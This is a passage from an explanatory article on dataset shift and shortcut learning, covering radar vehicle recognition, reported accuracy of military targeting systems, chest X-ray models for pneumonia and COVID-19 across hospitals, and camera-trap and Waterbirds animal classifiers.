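To find out what a network uses, one has to train it on whole images and then alter the test images. Belloni and colleagues did this, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter and to 27% when they masked the vehicle. Part of both losses may come from the blank areas, which the network had not seen in training. Geng and colleagues avoided that problem by replacing the clutter in the test images with other clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. So the networks used the clutter, even though the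 vehicle alone would have been enough.

### Dividing a decision among the regions

Li and colleagues put a number on the contribution of each region with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. The participants here are the clutter C, the vehicle V and the shadow S, and the proceeds are the network's raw score for the correct class. Start with an image in which faint noise replaces all three regions, restore the regions one at a time, and note how much the score rises at each step. The rise depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a region is its average rise over all six possible orders. For clutter this gives

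φ(C) = ⅓[f(C) − f(∅)] + ⅙[f(C,V) − f(V)] + ⅙[f(C,S) − f(S)] + ⅓[f(C,V,S) − f(V,S)]

where f is the score with only the listed regions visible and ∅ means none. Suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 3 with clutter alone, 4 with the vehicle alone and 1 with the shadow alone. Suppose it is 9 with clutter and vehicle, 5 with clutter and shadow, 6 with vehicle and shadow, and 12 for the whole image. The value of the clutter is then 1 + 0.83 + 0.67 + 2 = 4.5, or 37.5% of the total.

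In eight networks trained on MSTAR, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four it was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the largest clutter share, a small version of ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so choosing by test accuracy would have selected the network that relied most on clutter. A share of 50% doesn't mean that the network would lose half its correct answers on new ground, because the score behind the share is not a rate of correct answers. The shares also depend on what replaces the hidden regions.

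Li and colleagues then looked for the property of the grass that revealed each vehicle's class. One candidate was the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to that of the clutter, which differed between classes and followed the same pattern in the training and test sets. They rescaled the clutter in each image so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels, making the vehicle 3.5 to 5 times as bright as its surroundings regardless of class. The clutter's share fell, confirming that brightness was part of the cue. Networks with many parameters still relied on the clutter, probably through its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

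### A larger collection with the same shortcut

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They placed 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini cars to lorries, in five scenes (a city, a factory, sandstone ground, woodland and bare soil) and imaged them from a drone in two radar bands at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. They also shifted the vehicles away from the centre of the images. They report 194,324 images, counting each one once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya used the 97,375 images in one of those systems.

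The standard test randomly assigns 70% of these images to training and 30% to testing. Shaya's network reached 63.3% accuracy on this test using only the background, 25 times the accuracy of guessing. Because the vehicles are off-centre, their position might reveal their type, so he also trained a network on the masks without the radar images. It scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the result.

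The random split probably explains more. Moving the vehicles took time and money, so Liu and colleagues did not do it often, and many images show the same vehicle in the same spot from slightly different directions. A random split puts some of these images in the training set and others in the test set, which is the kind of leakage described in the first section. A network could then identify a vehicle by recognising where it was parked. Collecting images in five scenes does not prevent this if all five scenes appear in both sets.

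A second official test separates the scenes. Networks train on sandstone and bare soil and are tested in the city, the factory and the woodland. This is covariate shift. Shaya's accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Bare mask | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | not needed | 10.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
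| Training scenes (validation) | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| New scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Accuracy fell from 96.8% in validation to 22.8% on the new scenes. The network trained only on the vehicles scored eight percentage points higher there than the one trained on the full images, and it did better in each of the three scenes. The background helped identify vehicles in the training data because all 40 types stood on the sandstone but only 11 of them on the bare soil, so recognising the soil was enough to rule out 29 types.

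Relying on the background accounts for only a small part of the collapse, however, because the vehicle-only network also dropped, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of that loss comes from the vehicles looking different. Buildings and trees hide parts of them, and Liu and colleagues show how echoes from nearby trees can overlap a vehicle's own. The ground left in the vehicle-only images may also account for some of the loss. The square in those images is 80 pixels wide, but the typical box around a vehicle is 45 × 45, so about two thirds of the square is not vehicle.

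### Whether better networks avoid it

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar, meaning a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each and having the network fill them in. It did as well as ConvNeXt on whole images, scoring 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on the standard ATRNet-STAR test. Despite this training, it did better than ConvNeXt in every training run when the vehicle was hidden, by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes it scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on vehicles alone.

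Shaya concludes that the foundation model relies more on the background. The background-only scores support only the weaker claim that it can extract more from the background when it has nothing else. His explanation, which he has not tested, is that filling in hidden patches teaches a network a great deal about terrain. The comparison covers one foundation model and one training recipe. The ranking in new scenes seems to depend on the recipe, since Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with poor scores for both SARATR-X (19.5%) and ConvNeXt (16.5%).

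These results weaken Gwern's argument that modern networks would rarely repeat the tank failure. Shaya's ConvNeXt learned the background even though it had most of the protections on Gwern's list. It was convolutional, was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, received images with individually adjusted contrast, and trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies. Gwern's narrower point about average brightness still holds, because texture and the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings are different from a picture's overall brightness. Gwern was also right that heatmaps can expose such a fault. Heiligers and Huizing used one on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR classes. The radar networks failed less completely than the one in the legend, since 22.8% is nine times what guessing would give.

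### Changing the viewing angle

The depression angle can change as well as the scene. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR, and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Every network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles, so that adding angles did not add data.

Networks trained at a single angle averaged 87% on validation images from that angle, 58% at angles 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya summarises this as a loss of 15 to 20 points per 15°, but the first 15° lost 29 points, the second 19 and the third 13. Results also varied widely around these averages. Networks trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, but no selection of angles gave more than 41.6% at 60°. Shadow length changes fastest at shallow angles, although Shaya suggests that shadows and reflections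 change fastest when the radar looks down steeply. On flat ground, a shadow's length equals the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the angle. It shrinks from 3.7 to 1.7 times the height between 15° and 30°, but only from 1.0 to 0.6 times between 45° and 60°, so something other than shadow length must make 60° hard.

Training on more angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. For a test at 45°, training at 30° gave 71.0% accuracy, and training at both 30° and 60° gave 71.3%. Training at 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because half of the images came from an angle further from the test angle. The result might differ with many more images at every angle.

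In another experiment, the networks used the angle as a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on all 40 types at 15° but on only 30 types at 60°, then tested them at 60°. Accuracy on the ten missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°. The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of missing types to one of the 30 types they had seen at that angle. They had apparently learned that anything seen from so steep an angle must be one of those 30. Accuracy on the 30 familiar types was 68.6%, so a user could easily mistake such a network for a reliable one. Because an aircraft's crew knows the angle at which it took an image, Shaya proposes a rule that works without a better network. The crew would compare that angle with the training angles for each vehicle type and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large.

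Some changes do less damage. When Liu and colleagues trained SARATR-X on one radar band and tested it on the other, it scored 89.2%, compared with 96.4% on the standard test.

### Cutting out the vehicle or swapping the ground

If the ground misleads a network, the simplest remedy is to remove it. Segmentation marks which pixels belong to the vehicle, so the rest can be deleted. Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2% on MSTAR with segmented vehicles, so removing the ground barely reduces accuracy there. In the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's square, a cruder way to remove the ground, raised accuracy by eight points. Liu and colleagues compared ten networks on the same change of scene. HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as name it, did best at 33.6%, while the other seven networks that used ordinary radar images scored 12.9% to 21.6%. Two networks that also used the phase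 of the echoes, the position of each returning wave in its cycle, scored 26.1% and 29.7%.

Even with these gains, at least two thirds of the vehicles are misidentified. Testing on cut-out images also skips the step of finding the vehicle. People drew the boxes in ATRNet-STAR, but a system in the field has to find the vehicles itself, and the change of scene affects that step too. On a scale from 0 to 100 that counts both position and type, the best detector score was 95.5 on the standard test and 37.2 in new scenes.

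The alternative to cutting out the vehicle is to train on images in which every vehicle type appears on every kind of ground, so that the ground no longer predicts the type. Geng and colleagues, who measured the fall in accuracy to between 50% and 60% on swapped clutter, proposed doing this by pasting vehicles onto other clutter. Shaya lists this among the remedies that still need testing across a real change of scene. It could at most remove the misleading cue, since pasting a lorry onto new grass doesn't show a network what the lorry looks like half hidden behind a tree.

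### Reports from the field

There is much less public evidence about systems in military use. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the news site Defense One reported remarks by US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental recognition program. The program was trained on images from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident of being right 90% of the time, and he blamed the training data. The Air Force Times dates the test to 2021.

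If the reported figures are right, this is a severe case of dataset shift, made worse because confidence did not fall along with accuracy. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change lowered the accuracy. Shaya's results suggest that the angle alone could have caused most of the drop. Simpson did not give the number of images or define accuracy, and the Air Force has published no data against which to check his figures.

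More figures exist for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and which has since grown into a targeting system that also uses satellite and radar images. Most of them come from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg. Her February 2024 report, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), begins with a 2020 exercise in which the program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and the soldiers agreed with it. The Air Force Times and a summary by DeepLearning.AI, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, both repeat her overall figures. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

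The figure for bad weather is weaker evidence of dataset shift than the figure for a change of country. Fog and rain remove information from a picture, so any observer would do worse, and the 84% for human analysts is an overall figure that may not hold in fog. A jungle can hide things, but it doesn't blur the image. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book on Maven, the same models had been right 70% of the time in Afghanistan.

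In Ukraine the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The Maven team collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, then began to recover. This suggests that the training data caused the drop, because retraining could not have helped if the images had lacked the necessary information. How far the scores recovered is not public, and even the starting figures are uncertain. Manson said the team struggled to work out how to test an algorithm's accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

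## Pneumonia and COVID-19 in chest X-rays from different hospitals

Hospitals differ in their X-ray machines, how technicians position patients and how ill the patients are, much as the radar scenes differed in their ground. The evidence is better than for Project Maven because several hospitals have released large collections of labelled chest X-rays, so researchers can train a network on one hospital's images and score it on another's. External validation means scoring a model on labelled images from a place that contributed nothing to its training. An internal test uses held-out images from the training hospitals.

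Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested whether networks trained on X-rays from some hospitals worked as well on X-rays from others. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

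Part of this gap reflected a real difference in how sick the patients were. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The rest arose because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. The other two collections used stricter criteria. Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift therefore occurred together.

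### The area under the curve

Accuracy would be as poor a measure here as it was for rare tanks, since always answering "no pneumonia" would score 99% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, or AUC (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic"). A network gives each image a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting half:

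AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the image with the disease and s₋ is the score of the image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, because it always compares one image with the disease to one without, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. A real fall in AUC between two hospitals therefore means that the images or the labelling standards also differ.

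The network was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Its AUCs were:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The scores of the networks trained at a single hospital fell by 0.055 and 0.085 when each was tested on the other hospital's images. Neither network's score fell by a statistically significant amount on the Indiana images, but that collection had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

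### How the hospital becomes a predictor of disease

Training on images from both hospitals, which seems an obvious remedy, did not make the network noticeably better at ranking patients within either one. The pooled network scored 0.931 on the internal test, which combined images from both hospitals, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, about as well as the networks trained at each hospital separately. The higher combined score came from comparing patients across the two hospitals.

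For this to happen, the network must be able to tell the hospitals apart. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token wouldn't have been enough to hide the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images also gave the hospital away.

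As with the ragged moles in the first section, the same sign means a higher probability of disease where the disease is more common. The starting odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988 = 0.012 at the NIH. If a shadow on the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, seeing the shadow multiplies the odds by ten. The probability of pneumonia is then 84% for a Mount Sinai patient with the shadow and 11% for an NIH patient with the same shadow. Both figures are correct for the pooled collection, so a network that can recognise the hospital has a lower training loss if it uses the hospital as well as the lungs.

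Knowing only which hospital an image came from is enough to get a high AUC. At the overall pneumonia rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images come from the NIH. A rule could ignore the lungs and rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which happens in 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. To reach 0.931, given its AUC within each hospital, the pooled network must have ranked nearly every Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia above nearly every NIH patient without it.

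The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below its internal score of 0.931. This was still the highest of the three Indiana scores, so there is no sign that pooling made the network worse there, but pooling did make the internal score a poor predictor of the Indiana score. With a threshold chosen to catch 95% of cases, the pooled network wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test, but 77% in Indiana and 77% on the NIH images alone.

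### Changing the imbalance on purpose

The three collections differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall and the same rate in men and women. The column for the hospital alone is calculated from the rates, and the other two are AUCs from the study.

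| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose with the imbalance in either direction, and the gap between the internal and Indiana scores was significant in every set except the balanced one. This is strong evidence that information about the hospital inflated the internal score. The evidence that imbalance also harms performance elsewhere is weaker. All four unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, but the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced network's score (0.645 to 0.819) overlap, again because Indiana had so few cases.

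### COVID-19 from one source, everyone else from another

The hospital was a strong hint in the pneumonia study, but in early COVID-19 research the source of an image was often enough to determine its label. Researchers in 2020 had few X-rays of infected patients, so many took positive images from one public repository and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a model trained on this kind of data to see what it had learned. Their 2020 preprint, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year.

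Their first dataset combined the 112,120 NIH images, all from patients without COVID-19, with 408 images from the GitHub-COVID repository, 312 of which showed patients with COVID-19. The repository's images had been collected from scientific articles and websites. Sorting all the images by repository alone would give an AUC of 0.9996. For the second dataset, the researchers tried to improve on this by taking both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. The negatives were 96,270 images from one hospital, and the positives were 1,596 images from several hospitals and a later period. An image's repository still matched its label exactly.

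Networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's performance, which is right when measured from 0.5, the AUC for guessing. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built and audited hundreds of models, so the result did not depend on a single training run.

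A drop like this could also come from the complexity of the networks or from concept shift, a difference in what counts as positive. The simpler networks the researchers tried, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, showed the same gap. Concept shift explains little of it. Images in scientific articles usually show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish positives had a positive laboratory test and sometimes looked normal. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of the disease, the external score of the networks trained in Spain rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, and the internal score was still 0.973.

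### Saliency maps, generated images and a swapped marker

To find out which cues the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues first drew saliency maps. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image x with many reference images x′ and gives each pixel i the value

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the network's output and the derivative measures how strongly the output responds to that pixel. The average runs over the reference images and over blends between each of them and x. Suppose a network simply added three times the brightness of a pixel on the side marker to the brightness of a pixel in the lung. If the marker pixel is 0.6 brighter than in the reference image and the lung pixel 0.1 brighter, their values are 1.8 and 0.1, and the map highlights the marker.

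The real maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted side markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, and the outline of the heart and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally use any of these to look for COVID-19.

A saliency map on its own is weak evidence. It shows where a network responds but not what it responds to, so a bright patch over the lungs could reflect inflammation or just a scanner's contrast setting. It also works badly for cues that are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one kind of shortcut. Tests with these networks showed that sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely used public collection. Saliency maps may also misrepresent how the network works.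 Other researchers had found that maps for medical networks often miss the diseased area, which could mean that the map is faulty or that the network ignores the disease. DeGrave and colleagues checked their maps on 100 images by replacing the 10% of pixels with the highest saliency values, which changed the network's output more than replacing random pixels did.

They also used generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other. One network alters a negative X-ray to look positive, and the other is trained to distinguish the result from real positives. Another pair works in the opposite direction, and the training penalises any image that does not return to its original form after a round trip, which discourages unnecessary changes. Comparing an X-ray before and after the alteration shows what distinguishes the two groups. The generators made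 the lungs cloudier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the borders of the picture.

These images show how the two collections differ, but a classifier may not use all of the differences. The most direct test was to edit X-rays by hand. In one pair, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive patient it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, although this was also a large change on the logarithmic scale of the network's raw output. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as much effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, raised the probability from about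 0.001% to 0.8%. The network would still classify that patient as negative, so shoulder position was only one cue among several.

### The pandemic's other models

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed studies up to 3 October 2020 of models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search found 2,212 studies. They excluded most as irrelevant and another 258 for inadequate documentation, which left 61. They judged none of the models in those 61 studies to be of potential clinical use.

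Of these studies, 47 had only internal validation. Thirteen claimed external validation, but one of them tested on images that were also in its training data. The overlap went unnoticed because some public datasets, which Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", are assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. Sixteen studies took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia patients aged one to five, usually without saying so. A network could separate these patients from adults with COVID-19 by age alone.

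The review also cites a background-only control like the ones for radar images. Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the X-rays, and their network still identified the source collection with AUCs between 0.92 and nearly 1. It predicted COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

The verdict applies to the models as reported. Roberts and colleagues note that they excluded some high-quality papers because details were missing, and a model without external validation may still work. But none of the 61 studies provided enough evidence for hospitals to rely on the model it described.

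### External scores in 2025 and 2026

More recent networks often lose much less performance. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* tested five combinations of network and pretraining, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, foundation models pretrained on unlabelled photographs. The researchers trained them further on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays, and tested them on the NIH images and Stanford's CheXpert collection. The AUC fell by only 0.009 to 0.027.

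Foundation models do not explain the small drops, since the smallest, 0.009, belonged to a network with ordinary pretraining on labelled photographs. The data probably matter more. All the training images came from one collection, so learning to tell collections apart could not improve the network's performance in training. A mediocre network can also have a small drop. The AUC of one DINOv3 network fell only from 0.793 to 0.783, but even the higher figure means that it ranked more than one pair in five the wrong way round.

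Vision-language models, which process images and text together, have performed less consistently. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* explains that they are more advanced for chest X-rays than for other medical images because large collections pair each X-ray with the radiologist's report. MIMIC-CXR alone has more than 370,000 images with reports. The same review warns that foundation models are vulnerable to imaging artefacts. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* finds the evidence more mature for classification than for writing reports, where models still invent findings or omit real ones.

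*Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* tested whether three general-purpose chatbots could detect a breathing tube, a feeding tube or a central venous catheter in X-rays. Claude detected 58% of the breathing tubes in one collection and 14% in a set of 200 images from the Spanish hospital that supplied DeGrave's negatives. Neither test is clearly external, since outsiders generally don't know which public images a chatbot's developers used in training.

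Some of the other scores rose, including specificity, the share of patients without a catheter whom a model classified correctly. It rose from 9–28% to 64–70% across the three models. The study attributes the low original figures to the first collection, in which 97.8% of the patients had a catheter. But specificity counts only patients without one, so the frequency of catheters cannot change it directly. Only about one patient in 45 lacked a catheter, so the original figures may be based on few images, or on unusual ones.

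### Using the hospital as information

There is a case for letting a network recognise the hospital. If pneumonia is far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, a doctor should suspect it more readily there, and a program should assign it a higher probability. A network used only at the hospital where it was trained will keep receiving images with the same tokens and from the same scanners, so its failure in Indiana would not matter to Mount Sinai.

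The argument is right that an estimated probability will be wrong if it ignores the local disease rate. In the study by Zech and colleagues, a network trained at one hospital gave badly calibrated probabilities at the other. But all patients at one hospital share the same hospital identity, so it can't help rank them by their likelihood of disease. A hospital that wants its own disease rate in the estimate can supply it directly, using methods that correct for a changed disease rate, instead of relying on a network to infer it from a metal token.

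Cues that vary within a hospital are riskier. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The study didn't test whether the pneumonia network used this difference, but any network that did would make mistakes once somebody moved a scanner between departments. The doctor also knows which department the patient is in, so if the network and the doctor both adjust for it, it is counted twice.

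A network's scores can also change over time within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 network that had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. Networks therefore need monitoring over time, even if they are used at only one institution.

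### What a test at another hospital can establish

Testing a network on a new hospital's own labelled patients shows how large its error is there, which an internal score cannot do. The margin of uncertainty depends mostly on how many of those patients have the disease. With 39 cases, Zech and colleagues reported an interval from 0.745 to 0.885 for their best network. If the score is much lower than the internal one, something has changed, but it takes further tests, such as relabelling the Spanish images, to find out whether it was the patients, the machines or the labels.

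A good external score is hard to interpret because a shortcut can work in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues trained some networks to recognise a patient's sex, and others to recognise whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Both kinds had AUCs above 0.94 on the other dataset. The researchers concluded that such cues could explain some of the COVID-19 networks' external score, and that only a minority of those networks' performance reflected the disease.

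The first conclusion is sound, but their data don't establish the second. Men were somewhat more common in the COVID-19 repository of both datasets, and a rule that ranked men above women would have had an AUC of about 0.54 on each. X-ray direction would not have helped. Front-to-back images, which staff often take of patients too ill to stand, made up 58% of the Spanish positives and 5% of the negatives. In the first dataset, they were less common in the COVID-19 repository (26%) than among the NIH images (40%), so a network that learned the Spanish pattern would have done worse than guessing on the first dataset. Other shared cues, such as the patient's position, may have contributed more, but nobody has measured how much.

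Zech and colleagues give an example of a fault that external validation could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" in the NIH collection show the tube. A network that detects tubes would probably do well at any hospital with the same practice. It would fail in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet. Exposing this fault requires X-rays of untreated patients, not more X-rays from a second hospital's wards.

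An overall score can also hide groups of patients for whom the network does worse. *Applications, image analysis, and interpretation of computer vision in medical imaging* cites research in which vision-language models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and even more often in groups such as Black women.

Finally, software that ranks old X-rays correctly may not help a doctor with a new patient. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a clinical trial called LuAna, describes how the developers first tested their software on 1,092 X-rays from outside its training data. The AUC was 0.84 for tuberculosis and between 0.81 and 0.96 for six other findings. At the chosen threshold, the software caught every collapsed lung but only 55% of the cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse. A check on 30 live cases found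 no statistically significant differences, which is weak reassurance from so few patients. In the trial, sites start using the software one after another, a stepped-wedge design that lets researchers compare care with and without it.

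## Animals classified by their background

Photographs of cows usually show them on grass, so grass predicts "cow" much as the hospital predicted pneumonia. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial labelling service. It identified a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another cow by the sea, the top five included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are too few to establish how often this happens.

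### Camera traps at new sites

To count the errors, Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a picture whenever something warm or moving passes. The camera stays put, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next, and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset has 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The researchers took a convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on pictures taken on even days at ten of the sites. They tested it on pictures taken on odd days at the same sites and on pictures from nine other sites.

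The network mislabelled 19.1% of the animal pictures at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones. Label shift probably accounts for little of this gap, since the mix of species was similar in the two test sets. More pictures from the same sites would not have helped much. In a supplementary experiment on cropped animals, quadrupling the pictures per site raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

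Cropping also tests whether the background causes the errors. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, for both training and testing, the error rate fell to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. The gap halved, from 22 points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. A little background remains in the corners of each box. The animals also look different, because sites differ in camera type, flash, distance and angle. For example, the network labelled one bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon. Similarly, hiding the ground around the radar vehicles reduced the loss of accuracy in new scenes, but most of the loss remained.

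Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than identifying them did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the detectors scored about 77 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones. They scored about 85 at both when the researchers counted only the most confident detection in each burst of pictures. A wildlife project could therefore use a detector to discard empty frames at a new site, and have people identify the animals until it has labelled pictures from there.

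Even the scores for familiar sites are favourable, because Beery and colleagues split the training and test pictures by alternating days. They did this to avoid the seasonal changes in vegetation and species that a single cut-off date would have added. A project that trains on spring pictures would probably do worse in autumn, even with its cameras in the same places. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) notes that most earlier systems had used the same sites for training and testing, so their published scores estimate performance only at familiar sites. *WildIng* (2026) combines the 2018 pictures with pictures from the Serengeti to test what happens when a model trained on one continent is used on another.

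### Waterbirds, a dataset with a planted shortcut

Camera-trap sites differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the background. To control the background, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. This bias is deliberate, so that researchers can test remedies for it. The wolf-and-husky classifier was also given its fault deliberately, but to test explanations.

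| Group | Training images | A rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four counts with the two kinds of bird swapped. The counts above follow Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset and report 56 waterbirds on land.

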